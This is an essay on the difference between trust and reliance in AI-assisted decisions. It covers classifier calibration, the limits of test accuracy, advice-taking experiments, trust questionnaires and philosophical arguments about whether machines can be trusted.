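# Trust and Reliance in AI Systems, and What Interpretability Should Give Users

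## Classifiers, their explanations and the people who use them

To rely on an AI system is to act on the assumption that it will do something, as when a doctor treats a patient because a program flagged an X-ray. Trust is an attitude in which a person accepts being vulnerable to the system and expects it to do what they want. The two often go together, but a doctor may follow a program she distrusts because she has no time to check it, or overrule one she trusts. Much of the research on trust and reliance concerns interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs, and methods for improving it. One hope behind this work has been that users who can see why a system gave an answer will trust it and use it well. But an explanation can make people more willing to follow a system without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

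Most of the experiments study a classifier that advises a person, called the user, who makes the decision. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a patient or loan applicant.

### What a classifier puts out

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several categories, usually with a score for each. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks that take a chest X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and output a probability of pneumonia. Commercial products show more than a single probability. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the tool studied in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025), scores each of ten findings from 0 to 100, including a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, and uses a heatmap to show the location.

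The last layer of the network produces a raw value for each category, and a function called softmax turns these values into scores. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw value and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Raw values of 2 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "clear" become scores of 0.88 and 0.12. The system reports the category with the highest score or, where missing a case could do serious harm, reports pneumonia whenever its score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Zech and colleagues set theirs so that the model caught 95 percent of the pneumonia cases in each test set. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Hospitals may set different thresholds, so a score reported as "pneumonia" in one may be reported as "clear" in another.

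A score of 0.88 does not guarantee an 88 percent chance of being right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the example of a network that judged whether images contained a vehicle and gave scores too close to 0 and 1. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, attributes this kind of overconfidence to training, which usually pushes the score of the labelled category towards 1 without accounting for how often the model will be wrong.

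A classifier's scores are calibrated when they match the observed frequencies. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that gives 10,000 people a probability of having a disease. If the classifier is calibrated, 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent have the disease.

Developers can adjust scores after training to bring them closer to this ideal, but calibration remains a property of a group of predictions. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that nobody can check it on a single prediction. Calibration can also be gamed. A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time and gives every output a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone pick out the errors. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) describes a milder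 form of this problem, in which a well-calibrated model may give the same score of 0.7 to an easy case and a hard one.

Users also need context to interpret a score, and the screen rarely shows it. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, point out that one breast-screening product scores from 1 to 10 while another uses percentages, and that a software update can turn last year's 3 into a 2. They want hospitals to run each product on their own past cases and show two error rates beside the score. In their illustration, a threshold of 0.2 has a false discovery rate of 98 percent, which means that 98 of every 100 patients who score 0.2 or higher have no cancer. The false omission rate is 0.24 percent, so about 1 in 400 patients below the threshold does have cancer. Without these figures, a radiologist can tell little from a score of 0.2 except that higher is worse.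 When Bernstein and colleagues wrote, it was still an untested hypothesis that seeing the two rates would improve radiologists' decisions.

### Test accuracy and the case in hand

Developers hold back part of their data during training and use it as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier labels correctly. It is the figure users are most likely to have heard, but it can mislead them even about the system as a whole.

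One reason is that some categories are much more common than others. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI* (2025) studied dog and cat X-rays in which 84 percent of the findings were normal. A reader who answered "normal" every time would have been 84 percent accurate.

The other reason is that test results apply to future cases only if those cases resemble the test set. Zech and colleagues tested this on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

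Part of the model's score on films from its training hospitals had little to do with lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2 percent of the NIH films, so ranking films only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the image alone for more than 99.9 percent of films from these two hospitals. When the researchers built training sets with equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, the model did as well on films from Indiana as on films from the training hospitals. When they made the rates differ tenfold, it did better on films from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

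The problem has persisted since 2018. In *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* (2026), the same model had an AUC of 0.95 on a collection of children's X-rays from Guangzhou and 0.75 on images from a pneumonia-detection challenge. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks cases. According to *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (2026), most radiology AI benchmarks leave out calibration.

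Even if the test cases resemble the user's cases and the accuracy figure is exactly right, that figure is still an average. Suppose, for example, that a doctor and a classifier each read the same 100 chest X-rays and answer "pneumonia" or "clear".

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

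The doctor alone gets 70 films right and the classifier gets 80. They disagree on 30 films, and because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. The classifier is right on 20 of these and the doctor on 10. They also agree on 10 wrong answers, where nothing on the screen would prompt the doctor to reconsider. She doesn't know this breakdown while she is working. When they disagree, she has only the film, her own opinion and the classifier's, and she knows that the classifier is 80 percent accurate. That figure is the same for every film, so it can't help her identify the 10 on which she should keep her own answer.

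### What else the screen may show

To help with this, designers often add an explanation, meaning information about why the model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. A user may meet any of these:

- A feature attribution gives each feature of the input a number for its contribution to the output, for instance so much for the patient's age and so much for the fever.
- A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions to which the output is most sensitive.
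- A counterfactual is a minimal change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the same X-ray without the shadow at the base of the left lung.
- Similar examples are other cases that resemble the present one, which the user can compare with it.
- A concept-based explanation ties the output to ideas the user already works with, such as "fluid in the lung", in place of pixels.
- Written reasons are sentences that give grounds for the output in ordinary language.

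These explanations vary a lot in how useful they could be to a doctor. Saliency maps are the most common kind in medical imaging, and *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) identifies their main weakness. A map shows which part of the image the model was sensitive to, but not what it was responding to there. A bright patch over the left lung could mean the model had a good reason for its label or a bad one. Written reasons can be more specific, and they are easy to produce now that general-purpose models can classify images. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) had such models give either a label alone or a label with a short prose explanation, a list of visible features, or a set of if–then rules and the rule that best fitted the image.

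### How experimenters study advice

To study how people use a classifier's output, researchers mostly borrow the judge-advisor system, a procedure from older work on how people take advice from each other. The person is the judge and the AI system is the advisor. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge in such AI studies to around 2020.

A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. The participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rates their confidence in it on a seven-point scale. They then see the system's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and have to pick out the features the AI highlighted to show they have read it. Finally, they keep or change their first prediction. Some experiments add a stage. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* has clinicians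 judge alone, then with the model's prediction, then with its explanation as well. This separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

The method works because the user records a first judgement before seeing the advice. Suppose the doctor in the example has written down "clear" and the screen then shows "pneumonia, 0.88". If she switches, the experimenter can attribute the change to the advice and, knowing the true diagnosis, can tell whether it was an improvement. The 70 films on which she and the classifier agree don't show whether she relied on it, because a doctor who keeps "clear" after seeing "clear" may have relied on the advice or ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts reliance only where the two differ. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) went further and withheld advice that would only have confirmed the first answer, after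 a trial run with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that the advice supported.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 had people make their own judgement first. That overstates how common the procedure is, because they picked studies that measure whether reliance is appropriate, and the usual measures need a first judgement. The choice of participants is a bigger concern. In 20 of the 22 studies they were lay people or crowd workers, and results from paid volunteers doing an unfamiliar task may not hold for a radiologist at work. Seven studies also used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

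Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer also changes the behaviour under study. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people who had to attempt brain teasers before getting help from generative AI did better than those who had the help from the start. An experiment that asks for a judgement first may therefore overstate how well people would do with a system that, in daily use, shows its answer alongside the X-ray.

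### Where the question came from

People relied too much or too little on automation long before classifiers came with explanations. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on human operators and automation, and called these two failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator stops monitoring the automation properly or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the dangerous condition was. An alert that is wrong 98 times in 100, like the one in Bernstein and colleagues' illustration, encourages disuse. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who must run the system.

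Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), collected cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the plane into a crash. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, and wanted designers to aim for trust that matches what the system can do.

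In the 2010s, machine learning researchers took up the question of trust. Their systems were classifiers whose workings even the developers could not follow. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, a feature attribution method, in 2016 under the title "Why Should I Trust You?", and Lundberg and Lee published another, SHAP, in 2017. Explanations now seemed like a way to earn users' trust, and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) still lists increasing that trust among their purposes. Interest grew fast. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Google Scholar search for "trust in AI" returned 157 results for all the years up to 2017 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023 alone.

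Users only sometimes need to trust a system more. The paper-mill operators trusted theirs too little, and a display that increased their trust might have helped them. The crew of the Royal Majesty already trusted a navigation system that had failed, and a more convincing display would have given them even less reason to check their position.

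## Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

One of the most cited definitions of trust in AI comes from Lee and See, who call it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust becomes relevant when a doctor has a new patient and can't be sure a pneumonia classifier's output is right, but not when she tries the classifier on old X-rays whose diagnoses she already knows, because then she isn't depending on it. Some philosophers hold that trust also requires goodwill or commitment from the trusted party, but Lee and See's definition does not.

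### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See found that earlier writers disagreed about what trust is. Some treated it as an expectation, some as a willingness to act, and some as the act itself or the resulting vulnerability. Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For example, a doctor might read that a classifier caught 95 percent of pneumonia cases in a test (a belief), feel comfortable depending on it (an attitude), plan to use it on her night shift (an intention) and then follow its advice (a behaviour).

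*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) puts trust closer to action, defining it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The paper is about people in organisations, not machines. The person trusting expects the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Their willingness depends partly on how ready they are to trust people in general and partly on how they judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

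Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. In this model, a person's actions depend on both how much they trust and how much risk they see. With the same trust in a classifier, a doctor might rely on it to decide which X-ray to read first, but not whether to send a feverish child home.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that makes his staff less willing to bring him any. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts, and so appear to trust him, because she knows a powerful manager would punish him for harming her and therefore sees little risk.

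*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review in Nature Reviews Psychology, distinguishes trust in an AI system from the behaviour it can lead to. People form an impression of how trustworthy a system is, which the review calls perceived trustworthiness. This impression leads to trust, and trust can lead to trusting behaviour, such as following a recommendation or handing over a task. The system's actual trustworthiness influences the impression but doesn't determine it, because people judge from limited and sometimes irrelevant cues. For example, a reliable classifier with a clumsy interface could make a poor impression.

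Everett and colleagues add that people judge AI systems on moral grounds as well as on performance, and may ask whether a chatbot is sincere as well as accurate. They also warn that the sequence is "far from a rule", since people sometimes trust a system without using it, or use it without trusting it.

### The four combinations

Four hypothetical doctors use the same classifier. The first has seen it do well on her own patients and is comfortable depending on it. When it flags a film she had read as clear, she changes her mind. She both trusts the classifier and relies on it. Lee and See consider this the usual pattern, in which people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't.

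Another doctor trusts the classifier just as much, but uploading a film takes four minutes and her patient is struggling to breathe, so she reads the film without relying on the classifier. Lee and See note that operators commonly don't rely on automation they trust because they may have no time to engage it, or the effort may outweigh the benefit. A faster upload might lead this doctor to use the classifier, but a display that increased her trust in it would not.

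A third doctor thinks the classifier raises far too many false alarms, but she follows its output anyway because she is alone on the night shift with no radiologist to call. Benk and colleagues describe this as "reliance without trust", meaning reliance with little or no trust. Mayer and colleagues had already pointed out that a lack of alternatives or outside controls can make people cooperate without trust. For instance, the hospital might require a CT scan for every patient the classifier flags. A doctor who orders the scan under that rule follows the classifier's advice, and this would count as reliance in most experiments. But she isn't relying on the classifier in the stricter sense of acting on the supposition that it is right, because she orders the scan to obey the hospital.

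The last doctor distrusts the classifier and doesn't rely on it. She closes its window and reads every film herself, but her decisions alone might not show this. If she is reasonably good at her job, her answers will match the classifier's on most films, and a manager who compared the two sets of answers could easily think she was following it.

### Evidence that the two come apart

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering problems, some written by people and some by AI, some right and some wrong. At first they saw no labels, and later the labels were either correct or swapped. They trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but said they avoided asking teaching assistants for fear of looking incompetent. They used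 AI heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student said AI was "terrible at math" but also the only option at 2 AM.

The study gives a believable reason why someone might rely on AI without trusting it, but eight students are too few to show how common this is. The researchers also had only the students' own accounts of how much they relied on AI, and never observed them using it for their coursework.

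*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) observed what people did. In the first of its four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.5 and had instructions to argue for a particular answer each time. Depending on the group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the student's own answer. At the end, the students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

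| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Average rating | Students who switched to its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

Ratings and behaviour fell together, so students' opinions of the chatbot probably affected whether they took its advice. But most students with the always-wrong chatbot still took its advice. Some would have switched anyway because they had felt unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimated how many by assuming that a student with no confidence in their answer would switch half the time by chance and a fully confident one never would. By this estimate, an average of 40 percent would have switched anyway, well below the 61 percent who did. The comparison between ratings and behaviour is a little unfair because the students gave their ratings after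 hearing whether the fifth piece of advice was right. Some may have thought better of the chatbot when they took the advice than when they rated it.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured the link between trust and reliance. They gave 208 crowd workers eight claims each to fact-check. For every claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and afterwards filled in a trust questionnaire.

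Trust scores and use of the AI's predictions had a correlation of 0.425. Squaring this gives 0.18, so differences in trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation between participants in how often they used the AI's predictions. Eight decisions give only a rough measure of a participant's habits, and random variation in them weakens the correlation, so other causes needn't account for all of the remaining 82 percent. The correlation also doesn't show that trust came first. Participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so those who had used the AI's predictions all along may have reported more trust to match.

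Warren and colleagues also report separate correlations for the three groups, all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These could combine into a positive correlation only if the groups differed a lot in both average trust and average use of the AI, and they didn't. One set of figures is therefore probably wrong. The positive overall correlation fits the other results better. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

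The kind of trust researchers ask about also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking to an AI system, and between 38 and 44 percent in each condition switched from approving to rejecting. Of several dimensions of trust in the analysis, only trust in the system's competence predicted the final decision, and not strongly. Everett and colleagues report a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

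People who build AI systems make the distinction too. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven decision subjects from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Both groups described trust in terms of vulnerability and positive expectations, much as Lee and See do, and added that the task has to be complex. According to the paper's summary, the interviewees in general separated trust from reliance and compliance, but according to its more detailed account, only the practitioners did. Some of them may have met the distinction in their training, since one had a background in human factors and another in human-computer interaction. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the distinction makes sense to people in the field than that they would all make it unaided.

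### Measuring the attitude

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The most common one in AI research is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Seven items are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually score it by reversing the negative answers and averaging all twelve, which assumes that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension.

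Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. In their study, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then rated the systems. If all twelve items measured one thing, a single underlying factor should explain how the answers varied together. A one-factor model fitted the answers poorly, and the fit was acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as two separate factors.

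A single average can therefore hide important differences between users. Suppose one user answers 4 out of 7 to every item because she has no strong view. Another answers 6 to every item, agreeing both that she is confident in the system and that it is deceptive, perhaps because it is usually right but sounds equally sure when it is wrong. After reversal, the first user scores 4 and the second about 4.3, though a designer would want to treat them quite differently.

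Scharowski and colleagues describe two other weaknesses in how researchers use such scales. By one estimate, more than half of publications change the wording of a validated questionnaire, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and researchers rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing. Some questionnaires also measure people's opinions of a system's qualities instead of their trust in it. The scales listed in Everett and colleagues' review range from 3 to 40 items and include both "I trust the system" and "The system performs the task accurately". A user could agree with the second statement and still not want to depend on the system when a patient's life is at stake.

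Other researchers measure intended reliance, which lies between attitude and action. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a conventional dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions. Only the chatbot used AI, so the researchers couldn't count how often people accepted AI advice in both conditions. Instead, they asked people how willing they were to use the system for later decisions. The answers are closer to behaviour than answers to a general question about trust, but they are still people's predictions about themselves.

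### Measuring the action

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which people judged listings from the German market with AI advice, calls this "adherence". The rate can be calculated without a first judgement, so it also works when people see the advice from the start. But if the doctor in the earlier example ignored the classifier completely, her agreement rate would still be 70 percent, because her own readings matched its output on 70 of the 100 films.

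The switch rate leaves those films out, because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer. The doctor and the classifier disagreed on 30 films. If she switches on 12 of them and keeps all her other answers, her switch rate is 40 percent, while her agreement rate is 82 percent. Both figures describe the same behaviour, but the agreement rate, reported alone, would make her seem far more dependent on the classifier. The figures in the table from Jones and colleagues' experiment are switch rates, because the chatbot always disagreed in the fifth conversation. They also allow for chance, which is useful because people who are unsure may change their answers whatever the advice.

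When people give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure how far they move. Weight of advice, a measure from older research on advice-taking, is the distance a person moved towards the advice divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of pneumonia at 30 percent, the classifier gives 80 percent, and she settles on 50. She has moved 20 of the 50 points between her first estimate and the classifier's, so her weight of advice is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. It would be 0 if she ignored the classifier, 0.5 if she split the difference, and 1 if she adopted its estimate.

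The formula works poorly when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the doctor starts at 78 percent, sees 80 and then drops to 76 after another look at the film, her weight of advice is −1, as if she had strongly rejected advice she almost entirely agreed with. If she starts at exactly 80, her weight of advice is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Some researchers have tried to measure trust with the trust game from experimental economics. One player sends money to another, who decides how much to return, and the amount sent is the measure of trust. Everett and colleagues doubt that this works well when the second player is an AI system, because such a system is unlikely to value money as a person does.

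None of these measures shows whether following the advice was a good idea. To judge that, researchers have to separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

### Measuring one and reporting the other

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments from 2019 that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. They reported that heatmaps and example-based explanations increased trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues found that revealing the inner workings of an algorithm that made university admissions decisions helped people understand it but did not change their trust as measured by a survey scale.

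These two results don't contradict each other, though a reviewer who went by the word "trust" would count one for explanations and one against, and call the evidence mixed. Explanations could have made people follow the hotel-review system more often without changing their attitude to it. The experiments can't establish whether this happened, because they used different tasks and explanations. To find out, researchers would need to measure both attitude and reliance in the same experiment, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend.

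Confusing trust with reliance can mislead researchers in two ways. Researchers who use only a questionnaire may assume that people who report trust will follow the system. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Researchers who record only behaviour may assume that people who follow a system trust it. A hospital could make the same mistake if it required doctors to act on every alert and then took the rise in follow-up scans as a sign that they trusted the classifier more.

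Some researchers still used "trust" to mean reliance in late 2026. Jones and colleagues write in their summary that participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, "83% vs 65%", but those percentages measure how often participants took the advice.

### Whether the line holds

Some researchers doubt that attitude and action are so distinct. Raees and Papangelis note that the definitions are contested, and that some work uses the term "demonstrated trust" for following advice because one considers it trustworthy. Everett and colleagues think it is difficult, and perhaps undesirable, to separate trust from a person's expectations of what a system can do. One could even argue that a willingness to depend on something means little apart from what a person would do. If a doctor said on a questionnaire that she trusted the classifier but never let it affect a decision, her colleagues would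 have good reason to doubt her. Behaviour might be better evidence of trust than a questionnaire answer, because following advice puts something at risk.

Part of this objection concerns the distinction between perceived trustworthiness and trust. "The system is reliable" and "I trust the system" are hard to tell apart, but both describe what someone thinks. Their overlap therefore doesn't affect the distinction between trust and reliance, which is an action.

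The point about the doctor is stronger, because an attitude that never affected behaviour under any conditions would hardly count as trust. This is compatible with Lee and See's account, in which trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so behaviour is good evidence of trust only if those influences stay the same.

Jones and colleagues' experiment shows how treating reliance as a measure of trust can mislead. In the fourth conversation, students who disagreed with the chatbot, which was always wrong, switched to its answer 35 percent of the time. They then learned that it had been wrong again, yet in the fifth conversation, those who disagreed switched 61 percent of the time. If switching measured trust, the students' trust would have nearly doubled just after the chatbot's fourth error in a row. A likelier explanation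 is that the early conversations covered the questions the students had felt surest about, while their average confidence on the fifth question had been only 21 percent.

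## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Lee and See's definition of trust allows people to trust machines. Many philosophers set a stricter standard. They hold that trust is reliance plus something more, so people rely on many things, such as ropes, lifts and tides, but trust only a few of them. If machines can't supply the extra element, a doctor can rely on a pneumonia classifier but can't trust it, however accurate it is.

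Psychologists distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action, so they can describe a person as trusting a system without relying on it. Most philosophers instead treat trust as a special kind of reliance, so for them trust requires reliance. The doctor in the previous section who believed in the classifier but had no time to upload the film trusted it by Lee and See's definition. Most philosophers would say she wasn't trusting it with that film, because she wasn't depending on it for anything.

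### What trust adds to reliance

Goldberg's *Trust and Reliance* (2020) defines reliance as acting on the supposition that a person, artefact or natural process will do something. Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the examples of a ticket seller, a microwave door and a tide that a sailor expects at half past eight. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Holton points out that reliance doesn't require belief. A climber who grabs an old rope because nothing else is within reach relies on it to hold, whether or not she believes it will.

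Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), proposed that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on goodwill. Her example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. In Baier's view, a person who trusts accepts being vulnerable to someone else's ill will without expecting any. Trust and reliance often mix. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoned food because poisonings are bad for business, and also trust him not to want his customers hurt.

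Holton objected that relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. It doesn't seem necessary either, since a patient can trust a surgeon who dislikes her if she thinks he takes his duties seriously.

Holton himself suggested that trust involves a readiness to feel betrayed. This excludes the trickster, who may be annoyed if his victim sees through him but can hardly feel betrayed. It also explains how grabbing a rope differs from taking a哈partner's hand for a climber who thinks both equally likely to hold her. She trusts her partner if she takes the hand, but only relies on the rope. Giubilini, who applies the example to AI on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, adds that the climber could in principle calculate whether the rope will hold, and even whether her partner's muscles are strong enough, but not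 whether he will be willing to make the effort.

Hawley, in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), explained trust in terms of commitment instead. Trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it, while distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither attitude fits. An office worker doesn't rely on her colleague to bring her lunch, but since he never said he would, she doesn't distrust him either.

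### The argument against trusting AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI systems lack whatever the extra element is. Hatherley reached the same conclusion about medical AI in the same year. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, disagree with the argument but set it out clearly. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Something can be trustworthy, and not merely reliable, only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
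2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems can't be trustworthy, though they can be reliable.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by testing AI against five conditions for trust between people. The first three are that the person who trusts is confident the other party will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what they do. Ryan accepts that these can hold for AI. The other two are that the other party could betray the person, and that the person thinks the other party acts from goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan thinks AI fails these two because it feels nothing and can't bear moral responsibility.

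Some accounts of trust leave out betrayal and motive, and treat trust as a calculated prediction of what someone will do. Ryan says these accounts describe only reliance, and borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter to show why. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and may call him reliable, but they don't trust him.

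The appeal to betrayal is less convincing. Ryan discusses a thought experiment in which the philosopher Herman Tavani has a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light, even though his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice. People may well have this feeling, so the argument depends on whether the feeling is fair. We can't judge that without already knowing what kinds of things can owe anybody anything, which is what the two sides disagree about.

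Ryan also worries about responsibility. In 2019 a European Commission expert group published guidelines for trustworthy AI that count the technology itself among the things that should be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Ryan argues that if a self-driving car crashed because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying the car had acted on its own. Calling the car trustworthy makes that excuse easier, since on Ryan's account anything that deserves trust can also be held responsible. Ryan doesn't object to trusting the people and companies behind AI. For example, someone who buys from eBay relies on the site's algorithms and trusts the company to deal with fraud.

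This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that the argument is sound. Patients trust nurses and still hold hospitals responsible for nurses' mistakes, so trusting one party need not excuse another. We would need experiments to find out whether people who talk about trusting AI blame its makers less.

Giving up the word "trust" also has a drawback. Giubilini points out that if AI systems are the wrong kind of thing to trust, they are also the wrong kind of thing to distrust. We could then say only that the doctor who closed the classifier's window was not relying on it. That leaves out her suspicion, which would still affect how she worked if the hospital ordered her to use the classifier.

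### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), argues that to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to consider whether it will do its job. On this account, trust does not always require the trusted party to have motives or obligations. The person who trusts tends to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, and also tends to dismiss questions about whether to accept this. A climber who trusts her rope climbs without thinking about its strength. A person who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists without wondering whether the listings are right.

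Nguyen thinks people do this to make outside things work almost as parts of themselves. This offers an answer to the point about betrayal. Nguyen thinks people can feel betrayed by a tool in the same way they sometimes feel betrayed by their own memory or hands, which have no goodwill to withdraw.

If Nguyen is right, the argument fails at its first step, and a doctor trusts a classifier once she has stopped questioning whether its outputs are correct. But the account has awkward results when applied to people. If Kant's neighbours stopped thinking about whether he would be on time, they would count as trusting him, which Baier denied. And someone can apparently trust while still asking questions, like a father who trusts his daughter to be home by eleven but checks the clock at 10:55. Nguyen could accept both results and reply that the unquestioning attitude is important enough to be called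 trust. The attitude is certainly important for users, because a doctor who has stopped questioning a classifier is in a different position from one who follows it warily, even if they have made the same decisions so far.

*Caveat Usor*, an essay on trust in AI, accepts that people can trust AI in Nguyen's sense, which means taking an unquestioning attitude toward it, but argues that they should never do so blindly. They should combine trust with "epistemic vigilance", a disposition to suspend that attitude when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilant users don't actively look for such signs, because looking for them would be incompatible with trust.

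This kind of vigilance may not be enough for a classifier. It works when errors come with warning signs, as when a program crashes or calls an obviously broken leg healthy, but someone has to look for errors that come without them. The network that Zech and colleagues tested could partly rank films by the hospital they came from, and a score produced this way would not look odd to a doctor. A doctor would also have no reason to suspend her trust on the 10 films in the earlier example that she and the classifier both got wrong.

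### A separate kind of trust for machines

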